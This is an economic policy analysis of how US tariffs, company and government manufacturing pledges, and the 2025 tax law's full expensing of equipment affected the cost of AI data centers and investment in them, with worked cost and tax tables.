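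The November proposal also leaves out semiconductors and other goods covered by Section 232, and it exempts IT equipment, according to 안 (2026), in *[美 과잉생산 관세]반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져…부담은 비(非)232조 품목으로*, an article in South Korea's Electronic Times. If the final version keeps these exemptions, the new duties would raise the cost of a data center's electrical equipment much more than that of its servers.

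The chip tariff itself is the larger threat to the server exemption. The January proclamation allows for a second, broader phase, and the Commerce Department was due to report by 1 July on whether the data center exemption should continue. That report had not appeared by late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). The same week, Tom's Hardware relayed a report that officials might drop the exemption (*Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said that a broad chip tariff is planned, with relief for companies that commit to US manufacturing (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). The exemption was still under review in October.

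### The bill for one data center

The value of the exemption depends mainly on how much of a data center's cost is servers. *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), by CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies, estimates that a 25% tariff on semiconductors and servers would act as a 15.6% tax on data center construction. Dividing 15.6 by 25 implies that the taxed hardware makes up about 62% of the cost. Similarly, Alphabet spent about 60% of its technical investment in late 2025 on servers and the rest on data centers and networking equipment.

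The example applies this share to a $10 billion data center. The other shares are assumptions: half of the $2 billion in electrical and cooling equipment is imported, and imported metal makes up a tenth of the $1.8 billion spent on land, labor and the building. The tariff on the imported equipment is 12.5%, the highest general rate since July, and the tariff on the metal is 50%. The calculation leaves out duties on Chinese goods from Trump's first term, which Biden kept.

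| Part of the data center | Cost ($m) | Imported ($m) | Duty with servers exempt ($m) | Duty with 10% on servers ($m) | Duty with 25% on servers ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and chips | 6,200 | 6,200 | 0 | 620 | 1,550 |
| Electrical and cooling equipment | 2,000 | 1,000 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| Land, labor and building | 1,800 | 180 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 10,000 | 7,380 | 215 (2%) | 835 (8%) | 1,765 (18%) |

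The 10% column shows what the developer would owe if the general duty applied to servers from Taiwan, and the 25% column shows what it would owe if the chip tariff applied to all servers, with no exemption. Compared with the 25% case, the exemption saves the developer $1.55 billion, seven times the duty it still pays.

The 2% figure depends on how customs officials classify the electrical equipment. If all the imported equipment were classified as metal products and taxed at 50%, the tariff bill with servers exempt would rise to $590 million, or 6%. The value of the exemption depends on the type of data center. Stargate's projected cost of $56 billion per gigawatt, compared with a typical $9–11 billion for a building without chips, implies that servers make up more than 80% of the total. At that share, a 25% duty on servers would cost about $2 billion on a $10 billion project.

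The baseline for judging the 2025 policy turn is Biden's course, which included neither the reciprocal tariffs nor a tariff on AI chips. Compared with that baseline, the developer is $215 million worse off. The exemption is a large benefit compared with a 25% tariff on servers, but it removed most of a cost that the same administration had created or threatened. It therefore can't explain why companies would spend more than they had planned before the election.

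A tariff on servers could still lead companies to build abroad, because no US duty applies to a server installed in Canada or Abu Dhabi. CCIA's June analysis, as Stan describes it, found that a 25% tariff would put roughly $450 billion of planned investment at risk, a figure that includes capacity built elsewhere and projects that companies would cancel or delay.

By October, CCIA had doubled its estimate to about $900 billion for 2027–2031, or $180 billion a year. It assumed the same tariff rate but used a larger construction forecast and a later period. The annual figure is 31% of Goldman Sachs's forecast for US AI investment in 2026. A 15.6% rise in costs would put that much at risk only if construction keeps growing very quickly or companies are very sensitive to price. Companies have shown little sign of such sensitivity in 2026, since Amazon responded to higher memory prices by raising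 its budget. CCIA is also campaigning to extend the exemption to data centers below 100 megawatts, so it has a reason to prefer a high estimate.

### When capex rises because prices do

Meta gave the clearest example of tariffs affecting a hyperscaler's budget. On 30 April it raised its 2025 capex guidance from $60–65 billion to $64–72 billion, citing more data center investment and a higher expected cost of infrastructure hardware. Its finance chief, Susan Li, told analysts that the higher cost came from suppliers who source parts around the world, and that trade negotiations made the cost uncertain. Servers had become exempt from the reciprocal tariffs less than three weeks earlier, so Meta still expected other duties, or the risk of new ones, to raise its costs.

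The midpoint of Meta's range rose by $5.5 billion, or 9%. Meta didn't say how much of the increase was due to higher prices and how much was for additional data centers, so prices could account for anywhere from a small part of it to all of it.

The same problem affects all capex figures, because companies normally record import duties as part of the cost of the equipment. With a 25% duty on servers, the data center in the example would cost $11.8 billion instead of $10 billion, so recorded investment would be 18% higher with no additional computing power. If the developer kept to its $10 billion budget, recorded investment would be unchanged, but the developer would get 15% less for its money.

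Some of what looks like extra investment under the 2025 policy turn may be higher prices caused by tariffs. The four largest companies spent $416 billion that year, $10–39 billion more than if their 2024 growth had continued. If tariffs had raised the cost of everything they bought by 2%, higher prices would have accounted for about $9 billion of their spending, close to the low end of that range. The real amount was probably smaller, because the companies also build abroad and most of the duties began partway through the year.

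Prices have also changed for reasons unrelated to tariffs. According to CCIA, the number of digital processing units imported from Mexico fell 9% between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose about three and a half times. In the year to August 2026, the number fell another 24% and the value more than doubled. Part of the increase in value reflects servers becoming more expensive, as CCIA concludes, but an AI server in 2026 also does far more computing than an ordinary server did in 2019. Counting machines therefore understates the growth in computing power, while dollar totals overstate it when prices rise.

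### Early imports and delayed orders

A company that expects a tariff has a reason to pull its imports forward. Businesses across the US economy did this in early 2025, and goods imports surged before the April tariffs. Microsoft saw signs of pull-forward in the PC market, where tariff uncertainty affected its Windows sales.

Large data center operators show no comparable surge, and their capex growth slowed in the first quarter of 2025. These figures are worldwide, so they could hide a shift of deliveries toward the United States. But AI servers are poorly suited to stockpiling because they lose value quickly and earn nothing until a powered building is ready for them. Shortages of memory and advanced packaging also limited how many a company could buy early, and after 11 April the exemption removed most of the reason to do so.

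In 2026, companies have more reason to import early, because the exemption could end. The growth in server imports up to August is weak evidence that they did. News that officials might drop the exemption came only at the end of that month, although the January proclamation had already warned of a broader tariff. The hyperscalers had also raised their budgets for the year by about three quarters, which would have increased imports anyway.

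Uncertainty can also delay orders, since a company may wait to see which rules will apply. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta raised their 2025 guidance after the April tariffs, so any delays were too small to reduce their total plans. The effect may be greater for projects due to open in 2028 or later, whose developers will buy most of their servers after the government has decided on the exemption. Stan notes that these operators have to make an assumption about the tariff when they plan. If they import early, monthly server imports should rise before a new duty takes effect and then fall below their earlier trend.

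## Manufacturing pledges made in return for tariff relief

Since 2025 the Trump administration has used the threat of a broad chip tariff to win promises of US manufacturing, although no such tariff was in force by early December 2026. The White House puts the total pledged by companies and foreign governments at more than $9 trillion. Independent audits count between $4 trillion and $7 trillion of that as investment, and very little of the foreign governments' share is tied to a named project. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of Nvidia's AI chips, is the most plausible case of a company changing its plans because of tariffs. It raised its planned investment in Arizona from $65 billion to $265 billion in just over two years. The factories it added to its plans are unlikely to produce chips before late 2029.

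### The terms of the exchange

On 6 August 2025, when Apple's Tim Cook brought a larger pledge to the White House, Trump said that chips would face a tariff of about 100% but that companies building in the United States would pay nothing. The tariff that took effect five months later was 25% and exempted most AI hardware. *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick offered the same relief in September 2026 and warned that companies producing elsewhere should expect to pay.

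Few companies have published what they would get in return. The most specific terms are in the trade deal with Taiwan of 15 January 2026, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment* summarizes. It ties tariff-free imports to factory capacity:

- While a Taiwanese company is building new US chip capacity, it can import up to 2.5 times that planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties, and it pays a reduced rate on anything above the quota.
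- Once the project is complete, the company can import 1.5 times its new US capacity without paying them.

Suppose a company plans a factory that will process 100,000 silicon wafers a year. During construction, it can import chips from 250,000 wafers duty-free. After completion, the quota falls to 150,000, but the factory now makes 100,000 wafers' worth of chips in the United States, where no import duty applies. American customers can buy chips from 250,000 wafers tariff-free in both periods, so the company loses nothing by finishing the factory. But it gets most of the benefit years before the factory makes anything, which rewards companies for planning large factories and breaking ground early. The main safeguard is that the higher quota lasts only for an "approved construction period".

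The tariff relief could be valuable. If the planned factory would make $5 billion of chips a year, the company could import $12.5 billion of chips a year duty-free during construction. A 25% tariff on those imports would cost $3.1 billion a year, or about $14 billion over the four and a half years that TSMC's first Arizona factory took. For comparison, TSMC's plan to spend $265 billion on 12 facilities averages $22 billion each.

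So far, though, the relief has been worth much less than that, because the data center exemption applies whether or not a chip's maker builds in America. The April 2025 exemption also covered companies that had pledged nothing. A pledge mainly protects a company from a future tariff, and the terms of that protection were vague at first. The law firm Thompson Hine (2026) noted that the governments had not released the full text of the Taiwan deal in January, and Focus Taiwan reported that the final rates and quotas were undecided. USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* later confirmed that Taiwan would get preferential treatment.

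### What the company pledges contain

The headline figures measure very different things, though they look alike. For each company, the table shows what it had promised before, how many years the pledge covers, what the pledge counts, and what existed by late 2026.

| Pledge | Promised before 2025 | Period | What the figure counts | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, $600bn | $430bn (2021) | 4 years | Supplier purchases, wages, data centers, offices, television | Server plant operating in Houston |
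| TSMC, $265bn | $65bn (2024) | No end date | Chip factories, packaging plants, research center | One factory producing, a second built, more under construction |
| Nvidia, up to $500bn | No comparable pledge | 4 years | Value of AI hardware made in the US | Wafers for its Blackwell chips made in Phoenix |
| Micron, about $200bn | $120bn (2022) | More than 20 years for its largest site | Factories, and $50bn of research | First new Idaho factory due to produce in 2027 |

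Only TSMC's figure is mostly construction and equipment. Nvidia's is a forecast of output, not an investment total. In April 2025 Nvidia said that it and its manufacturing partners would produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States within four years. Partners such as TSMC and Foxconn own most of the factories, and adding Nvidia's figure to its customers' pledges counts the same servers twice.

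Some of the announced investments include older plans. The White House lists $200 billion from the memory chipmaker Micron as one investment, but a company spokesman told CBS News' *Trump touts over $20 trillion in new U.S. investments* that $120 billion of it dated from 2022 and had $6 billion of support from the CHIPS and Science Act, Biden's subsidy law for chip factories. Micron divided the $200 billion into about $150 billion for manufacturing and $50 billion for research, so the new manufacturing plans come to roughly $30 billion. Of the $16 billion listed for the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, $3 billion is new.

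That $30 billion could still matter for AI, because high-bandwidth memory has been scarce and Micron is one of only three large makers.

### Apple's pledges in dollars per year

Apple's 2018 and 2021 pledges each covered five years and its 2025 pledges covered four, so comparing the totals understates how much the pledged amount per year has grown.

| Date | Total ($bn) | Years | Per year ($bn) |
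|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 350 | 5 | 70 |
| April 2021 | 430 | 5 | 86 |
| February 2025 | 500 | 4 | 125 |
| August 2025 | 600 | 4 | 150 |

The annual amount Apple pledged grew by about 6.5% a year between its first two pledges. At that pace, a pledge in February 2025 would have been about $110 billion a year, $15 billion less than Apple promised. But prices rose much faster after 2021 than before. Adjusting for the extra inflation raises the trend to about $120 billion a year, which leaves only $5 billion a year unexplained.

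The August increase is harder to attribute to habit. It put Apple's annual figure $30 billion above the inflation-adjusted trend. Apple announced it less than six months after the previous pledge, on the day Trump offered to spare companies from a 100% chip tariff. The White House promptly put the $600 billion at the top of its August list. Fortune (2025) reported that Apple had also been seeking relief from tariffs on Chinese goods when it made the February pledge. Tariffs are therefore a good explanation for Apple's August pledge.

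It is less clear whether they changed what Apple spends. Apple (2025) says the February total includes work with thousands of suppliers, direct employment and Apple TV+ productions in 20 states. The company's worldwide capital expenditure was about $9 billion in fiscal 2024, less than a tenth of the $125 billion a year it pledged for the United States alone. The new pledge also overlaps with Apple's 2021 pledge, which ran until spring 2026 and so already covered the first 14 months of the new period, worth about $100 billion at the old rate.

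Some of the plans moved production to the United States. Apple had its AI servers made abroad before it announced a 250,000-square-foot plant in Houston, which began shipping them in October 2025. These servers run Apple's own AI features, so the plant adds little to the computing power available to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Apple also promised to buy billions of dollars of chips from TSMC's first Arizona factory, but the factory had already begun mass-producing Apple's chips in January 2025.

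### TSMC's growing plans for Arizona

TSMC has expanded its Arizona plans under both presidents. The amounts come from Global Construction Review, TSMC (2025) and TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

| Date | President | Total ($bn) | Increase ($bn) | Added to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Trump | 12 | 12 | First chip factory |
| December 2022 | Biden | 40 | 28 | Second factory |
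| April 2024 | Biden | 65 | 25 | Third factory |
| March 2025 | Trump | 165 | 100 | Three factories, two packaging plants, research center |
| July 2026 | Trump | 265 | 100 | Four or more factories and packaging plants |

At the groundbreaking for the fifth phase of the campus on 4 December 2026, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said the company was investing another $100 billion, and Trump said this brought the total to $365 billion. TSMC then explained that Wei had meant the $100 billion announced in July and that the official total was still $265 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). According to 黃's *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億* (2026), Lutnick had used the correct figure in his speech until Trump whispered the higher one in his ear.

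凤凰网's *台积电否认对美追加1000亿美元投资* (2026) reported that a White House official stood by the $365 billion figure even after the correction. EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026) reported that the White House also claimed more than 100,000 direct jobs. Wei's figures were 40,000 construction jobs, 18,000 new positions at TSMC and 20,000 indirect jobs.

Nearly everything TSMC has finished belongs to the $65 billion plan from before 2025. The first factory has been in volume production since late 2024. Construction of the second is complete, and Focus Taiwan reported in April 2026 that commercial production would start in the second half of 2027. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick Visits TSMC Arizona Fabrication Facility*, TSMC broke ground on the third in April 2025, but that factory had also been in the plan since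 2024.

By April 2026 TSMC had begun work on the later additions, starting initial work on a fourth factory and breaking ground on a packaging plant, according to the Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). Cirrone (2026) reported in *Trump to break ground on massive Arizona chip plant expansion* that 12,000 to 15,000 construction workers were on the new south campus in November.

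TSMC has given no end date for its investment, so the total can't be converted into annual spending. When an analyst asked for a date in July, Wei said the schedule "will depend on the market situation". The last $100 billion is therefore closer to an intention than a commitment, and TSMC can slow that spending if demand for AI weakens.

Two rough baselines help estimate how much of the $265 billion is unusual. TSMC's worldwide capital spending about doubled, from $30 billion in 2024 to a budget of $60–64 billion in 2026. If the Arizona plan had grown in proportion, it would have reached about $135 billion, leaving $130 billion unexplained. But Arizona's share was already rising before 2025. The plan grew by 54% a year from May 2020 to April 2024, and at that rate it would have reached about $171 billion by July 2026, leaving $94 billion unexplained. Neither baseline deserves much confidence,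 and the second rests on only three announcements. Still, they suggest that something beyond TSMC's general growth favored Arizona after 2024 and added roughly $100 billion to the plans there.

### Tariffs, customers and subsidies in TSMC's decision

Tariffs could plausibly have affected investment, mainly by changing where companies build. Demand for AI chips gives TSMC a reason to build factories, but it could build all of them in Taiwan at lower cost. It told investors in July 2026 that new overseas factories would lower its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later. At the revenue TSMC expected for the next quarter, about $45 billion, two to three points come to $0.9–1.4 billion a quarter, part of which is due to plants in Japan and Germany. TSMC must therefore have some reason besides demand for chips to accept the cost of building abroad.

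The size of the increases is also consistent with a response to tariffs. TSMC's plan for $65 billion came with a CHIPS Act grant of up to $6.6 billion, whereas the company announced another $200 billion under the threat of tariffs and without a comparable new grant. *TSMC Scales up U.S. Investment with $100B More* (March 2025), by the market research firm TrendForce, interprets the first $100 billion as a response to chip tariffs. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (July 2026) goes further and describes the second $100 billion as a result of the January trade deal.

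Wei gave a different reason in the same press release, saying the investment was to support "strong multi-year demand from our leading U.S. customers". On the earnings call that day, Wei thanked federal, state and city governments for their support but again attributed the expansion to demand. TSMC's behavior independently supports this explanation. According to Focus Taiwan, in January 2026 it moved production at its second Arizona factory forward from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers had urged it to. It was also planning 13 advanced factories and packaging plants in Taiwan, which no US tariff would encourage.

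The timing also suggests that the trade deal wasn't the sole cause. TSMC had already completed the purchase of a second parcel of land in Arizona by January 2026, as *TSMC's Arizona Plants Make Cutting-Edge Chips for Apple, Nvidia* reported, and it told investors about a cluster of factories there on the day of the deal. The company didn't wait for the terms, though it could have anticipated them because the two governments had been negotiating for months.

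Subsidies explain the start of the project better than its recent growth. FT Locations traces TSMC's Arizona expansion to the CHIPS Act, although TSMC announced the first factory in 2020, two years before Congress passed the law. Another possible reason for breaking ground in December is a federal tax credit that, as enacted, covers only chip factories where construction starts by the end of 2026.

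Customer demand is hard to separate from tariffs as an explanation, because American customers may want American-made chips to avoid the tariffs. A company that expects a 25% duty on chips from Taiwan has a good reason to ask TSMC for chips made in Phoenix. It may also fear a Chinese attack on Taiwan, which was a reason to diversify long before Trump's second term. The companies haven't disclosed how much weight they gave to each concern.

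Tariffs probably shifted part of TSMC's planned growth from Taiwan to Arizona, and the roughly $100 billion above trend is a reasonable upper estimate of the amount. The evidence that tariffs raised TSMC's worldwide investment is much weaker. Wei joked at the December ceremony that every meeting with the president cost another $100 billion, and the president almost certainly influenced the timing of the announcements.

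### The federal stake in Intel

Intel received money instead of tariff relief. In August 2025 the company agreed to sell the federal government a stake of about 10% for $8.9 billion. Of that, $5.7 billion had been awarded by the Biden administration under the CHIPS Act but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion came from an earlier award for secure military chips. Intel therefore got no more federal money than it would have if Biden's policies had continued. It gave up shares for money it had expected to receive as grants, though the cash came with fewer conditions and probably sooner.

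Government ownership may have made other investors more willing to support Intel, and Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion the following month. But six months before the deal, Intel had delayed the opening of its two-factory, $100 billion campus in Ohio until 2030, according to Global Construction Review. The stake might eventually improve the supply of AI chips if it helps Intel become a real alternative to TSMC. It can't have contributed much to the data centers of 2025 and 2026, because TSMC made the leading AI chips in them.

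### The Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese funds

Three Asian governments obtained lower tariffs partly by promising money. Their commitments have very different legal and financial structures, which Steptoe sets out.

Japan's $550 billion is for loans or equity in projects that the United States selects and that then pass a commercial review. The United States can select projects until January 2029. South Korea promised $350 billion, of which $150 billion is for shipbuilding. Payments of the remaining $200 billion can't exceed $20 billion a year, so they would take at least ten years, and Korea can slow them further if they threaten its currency. Taiwan's companies are to invest at least $250 billion, and its government is to guarantee another $250 billion of credit. A guarantee makes borrowing cheaper but isn't itself an investment, and the government pays only if a borrower defaults.

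The $250 billion Taiwanese figure may overlap heavily with TSMC's pledges. The Commerce Department called it "new" in January 2026 but didn't list the projects, and TSMC alone had promised $100 billion ten months earlier. Adding the Taiwanese figure to TSMC's total could count the same factories twice.

These funds could do more for AI than the corporate pledges, because they bring in money that American companies didn't already plan to spend. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, told Benzinga that foreign governments' promises, unlike company announcements, could add materially to US investment if they materialize. One of the first projects chosen for Japan's fund was the 9.2 GW gas plant near OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio. If the plant goes ahead with Japanese money that no one else would have provided, it would be the clearest link between a tariff deal and frontier AI investment.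 But a SoftBank subsidiary is developing the campus, so SoftBank had its own reasons to find power for it.

Most of the pledged money is not yet tied to a project. Steptoe could link only $217.7 billion of new spending under all the trade and investment agreements to named projects. It attributes this to a shortage of projects that are ready to build and the difficulty of raising so many dollars on acceptable terms. Japanese public institutions and banks, for example, have to borrow dollars or pay to hedge their yen.

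### Audits of the White House list

Trump has claimed much larger totals than the White House website lists. In an autumn 2025 speech, he put the commitments at $17 trillion when the site listed $8.8 trillion, according to *Separating Fact from Fiction in Trump's $17 Trillion Investment Claims*. By November he was claiming $21 trillion, and the site's total had reached $9.6 trillion.

Steptoe went through the Commerce Department's slightly different total of $9.49 trillion line by line:

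| Category | Amount ($bn) |
|---|---|
| Purchase orders and other activity that isn't investment in the US | 4,520 |
| Corporate spending that the administration credits to its policies | 850 |
| Wording that could refer to investment in the US, at most | 4,120 |
| New spending tied to named projects (part of the row above) | 218 |

The named projects make up 5% of the possible investment. PolitiFact's *Trump says the US secured at least $18 trillion worth of investments* cites a more generous analysis by Bloomberg Economics, which accepted $7 trillion of the White House's $9.6 trillion as real investment pledges. The two counts differ mainly in how they treat vague promises. Bloomberg also found that foreign governments had assigned only $128 billion out of $3.5 trillion, or less than 4%, to specific projects, The Daily Beast reported.

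Some entries on the list are duplicated or don't clearly describe investment. CBS News found that it included a joint US-Qatari promise to generate $1.2 trillion of "economic exchange", more than five times Qatar's annual output, and a target for two-way trade with India. It also listed the same $3 billion pledge from the food company Kraft Heinz twice. When CBS News asked about these points, a White House spokesman didn't address them, but said that Trump's dealmaking had secured trillions in investments, commercial opportunities and exports.

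Biden made a similar claim in 2024, when he said the CHIPS Act had attracted $640 billion of private investment. Economists told PolitiFact that this figure was also a sum of company announcements rather than money spent.

Bloomberg's analysis found that $2.9 trillion of the private pledges, more than 80%, were for AI-related infrastructure such as data centers. Many of the pledges cover four or five years. Goldman Sachs estimated US AI investment at $581 billion for 2026, and at that rate companies would spend $2.9 trillion in five years without any further growth. The 2026 rate may include some effect of policy, so the comparison doesn't prove that the effect is zero, but the pledges add no evidence of spending beyond what budgets and forecasts already show. The true total is also lower because the pledges double count Nvidia's hardware.

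Actual investment shows little sign of a surge across the economy. CBS News reported that US private investment was on course for about $5.4 trillion in 2025, around $100 billion more than a year earlier. Foreign companies made about $145 billion of new investments in the first half of 2025, compared with $144 billion a year earlier. The value of the investments they announced, however, had more than doubled, to over $270 billion between January and October.

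Such a gap is likely if the policy mostly changed announcements, but it is also likely in the first year of real projects, because a factory pledged in March will hardly show in the figures by June. Data for 2027 and 2028 will be a fairer test. Steptoe calculates that spreading the $4.12 trillion over ten years would take $412 billion a year, almost 30 times what foreign companies spent on new US sites in 2025. Fulfilling all the pledges would probably run into shortages of electricity, equipment and skilled workers, and some of the new projects would then displace others, including data centers.

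### New factories and the supply of AI chips

Companies building AI data centers in 2025 and 2026 couldn't use chips from factories TSMC had only just promised. TSMC's first Arizona factory took about four and a half years from announcement to volume production, and the second will have taken close to five. At that pace, the factories pledged in March 2025 would start producing between late 2029 and early 2030, and those pledged in July 2026 would start in 2031. Wei told investors that developing a new technology, building the capacity and raising output to high volume takes more than five years, and that there are "no shortcuts".

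Packaging adds another delay. TSMC's Phoenix campus already makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips, but the company can't yet do the advanced packaging in the United States. Its first American plant for advanced packaging is due before 2029. Until then, AI chips from Arizona depend partly on packaging plants in Asia, which TSMC is expanding quickly. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes sugarcane fields in the small city of Taibao becoming one of the largest packaging bases in the world.

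A factory in Arizona raises the world's supply of AI chips only if TSMC would not otherwise have built the same capacity elsewhere. If a tariff leads TSMC to build a factory in Phoenix instead of Taiwan, the number of chips stays the same and each costs more to make. The supply could fall for a time if construction takes longer in Phoenix. American data centers would gain protection against a blockade of Taiwan or an earthquake there, which may be worth a great deal, but they wouldn't get more computing power in an ordinary year.

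Some of the Arizona factories may add to the world's chip capacity rather than replace factories elsewhere. TSMC said in July 2026 that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion, and it was adding capacity for the same generation of chips in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan at once. In January 2026 it had named its own wafer supply as the main constraint on AI and Taiwan's electricity supply as its first concern about power, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. If Taiwan can't supply enough power or land for every factory TSMC wants to build, some of those in Arizona will be additional. In that case tariffs could help frontier AI in the 2030s, though TSMC would have benefited from being willing to build abroad under any president.

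The second factory is the only one in Arizona whose schedule TSMC clearly brought forward, by up to a year. It had been planned since 2022, and Wei attributed the earlier date to requests from American customers.

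## The 2025 tax law and the cost of buying servers

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Trump signed on 4 July 2025, lowers the cost of AI hardware more directly than any other part of the policy turn. It lets companies deduct the whole cost of a server from taxable profit in the first year. Trump called this kind of deduction "the most important thing in the whole tax cut" in a speech on AI policy (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Big Tech's big Trump tax win*). But compared with the rule that already applied in 2025, the law permanently saves companies only about $1.60 on every $100 of servers. It also lets them postpone much larger tax payments, and that extra cash matters more as their spending outgrows their income.

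### From gradual deductions to full expensing

A company pays tax on its profit, which is its revenue minus its costs. It can deduct wages and electricity bills in the year they arise. A server lasts for several years, so the ordinary tax rules spread the deduction for its cost over several years, which is called depreciation. The federal schedule for computers covers five years, but the deductions fall in six tax years because the first counts as half a year.

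In 2001 Congress began letting companies deduct part of the cost of equipment immediately, which is called bonus depreciation. Trump's 2017 tax law raised the share they could deduct immediately to 100%, known as full expensing, and scheduled a phase-out. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) gives the schedule as 80% in 2023, 60% in 2024, 40% in 2025, 20% in 2026 and nothing in 2027. The 2025 law permanently restored the 100% deduction for equipment that companies acquire after 19 January 2025.

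Servers, networking equipment and cooling equipment qualify, but a data center's owner still has to spread the cost of the building over 39 years. Some states, including California, Massachusetts and New York, don't follow the federal rule when they calculate their own taxes, according to BDO's *4 Key OBBBA Provisions Data Centers Need to Know*.

### The value on $100 of servers

All three rules let a company deduct the full $100 and differ only in when it can do so. The table assumes the 21% federal corporate tax rate and an 8% discount rate, which means the company values $1.08 next year the same as $1 today.

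| Tax year | No bonus ($) | 40% rule ($) | Full expensing ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.00 | 52.00 | 100.00 |
| 2 | 32.00 | 19.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 19.20 | 11.52 | 0 |
| 4 | 11.52 | 6.91 | 0 |
| 5 | 11.52 | 6.91 | 0 |
| 6 | 5.76 | 3.46 | 0 |
| Total deductions | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Present value of deductions | 87.6 | 92.6 | 100.0 |
| Present value of tax reduction (21%) | 18.4 | 19.4 | 21.0 |

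Full expensing is therefore worth $1.60 more than the 40% rule and $2.60 more than no bonus. The first figure applies to purchases in 2025, and the second to purchases from 2027, when the bonus would have disappeared. A company that demands a higher return gains more from early deductions. At a discount rate of 12%, the savings are $2.20 and $3.60.

Published examples give similar results. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors full expensing, calculates a gain of $25.74, or 2.6%, on a $1,000 computer system, using a simpler depreciation schedule and a 7% discount rate. In *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions*, written for the Tax Policy Center, Brosy (2025) estimates that expensing adds about $10 to the present value of deductions on $100 of computers. At a 21% tax rate, that is worth $2.10.

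Some popular accounts give a figure about ten times as high. Observer-Reporter's *The 'One Big Beautiful' Boom* (2026) describes the law as "essentially" a 20% discount on data centers. American Century Investments' *Is the 'One Big Beautiful Bill' a Boon to Big Tech?* (2025) gives the example of a $5 billion data center saving its owner $1 billion in tax in the first year, at a rounded tax rate of 20%. The $1 billion is the tax saved by deducting the whole cost, which the old law also allowed, but more slowly. The example also treats the building as if it qualified for the first-year deduction.

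The saving is a little smaller for a whole data center than for servers alone. In the Tax Foundation's example, a $1 billion project is 65% servers and similar equipment, 8% property depreciated over 15 years and 27% building. Under the table's assumptions, full expensing saves about 1.4% of the total cost compared with the 40% rule, and 2.3% compared with no bonus.

For the $10 billion data center in the tariff example, the tax law is worth about $140 million compared with the rules for 2025, or $230 million compared with the rules for 2027. The import duties on that project were $215 million, or about $170 million after the owner deducts them from taxable profit. The tax law therefore offsets most of the tariff cost in the first comparison and slightly more than all of it in the second.

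Brosy reports an official estimate that permanent full expensing will cost the government $363 billion over ten years. The Wall Street Journal (2025) reports a cost of $219 billion compared with keeping the 40% rule. The second figure is 60% of the first, about the same ratio as $1.60 to $2.60. Two correct estimates of the law's effect can therefore differ widely because they assume different baselines.

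### Tax postponed and tax saved

The law mostly lets companies that buy servers pay their taxes later. Spending $100 on servers cuts a company's first-year tax bill by $21 under full expensing, compared with $10.92 under the 40% rule. The company keeps an extra $10.08 that year, but pays it back in higher taxes over the next five years because it has no deductions left on those servers. Its lasting gain is $1.60, which comes from having the money sooner.

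Amazon's current US tax fell from $9 billion in 2024 to $1.2 billion in 2025, while its US profit rose 44.5% to $89.5 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima. It also recorded $11.1 billion of deferred US tax. Amazon says in its own account of its taxes that faster deductions don't change the amount it ultimately pays: "It just changes the timing of our tax payments."

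A company can put off the repayment for a long time by continuing to invest. Each year's new deductions replace the ones it has already used up, and the total tax postponed grows if its purchases do. In *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes*, Wamhoff and Gardner (2026) compare the result to an interest-free loan from the tax authorities. They work for the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a left-leaning research group that opposes the break.

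Estimates of how much cash the tax law would save Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft in 2025 range from $14–18 billion to more than $55 billion. American Century's lower figure covers only the faster deduction of investment costs, while Zion Research Group's higher figure covers three tax changes, including immediate deductions for research. Zion expected Meta to save $11 billion, or 31% of its free cash flow for the year, according to The Asia Business Daily, citing the *WSJ*.

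The lower estimate is reasonable for server purchases. American Century assumed the four companies would spend $305 billion in 2025. If 65% of that went on equipment, all of it in the United States, the extra saving of $10.08 per $100 would come to $20 billion. Some of the equipment is abroad, where the deduction doesn't apply, so $14–18 billion is about right. Only about $3 billion of the $20 billion would be a lasting saving.

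The companies' later filings help check these forecasts. The table combines the total tax breaks in ITEP's *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026) with depreciation figures from Groz (2026) and Zeballos-Roig.

| Company | All federal tax breaks, 2025 ($bn) | From accelerated depreciation ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 18.7 | About 12 |
| Alphabet | 18.4 | At most 3.8 |
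| Amazon | 17.4 | 6.5 |
| Meta | 13.7 | 5 |
| Total | 68.2 | About 24–27 |

Alphabet's figure is what remains of the $15.3 billion that Wamhoff and Gardner report for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla together, and part of that remainder is Tesla's. The depreciation column overstates the effect of the 2025 law because the companies would have had some accelerated deductions even under the old rules. Most of the rest of the $68.2 billion comes from tax breaks unrelated to buying servers, such as those for stock options and exports.

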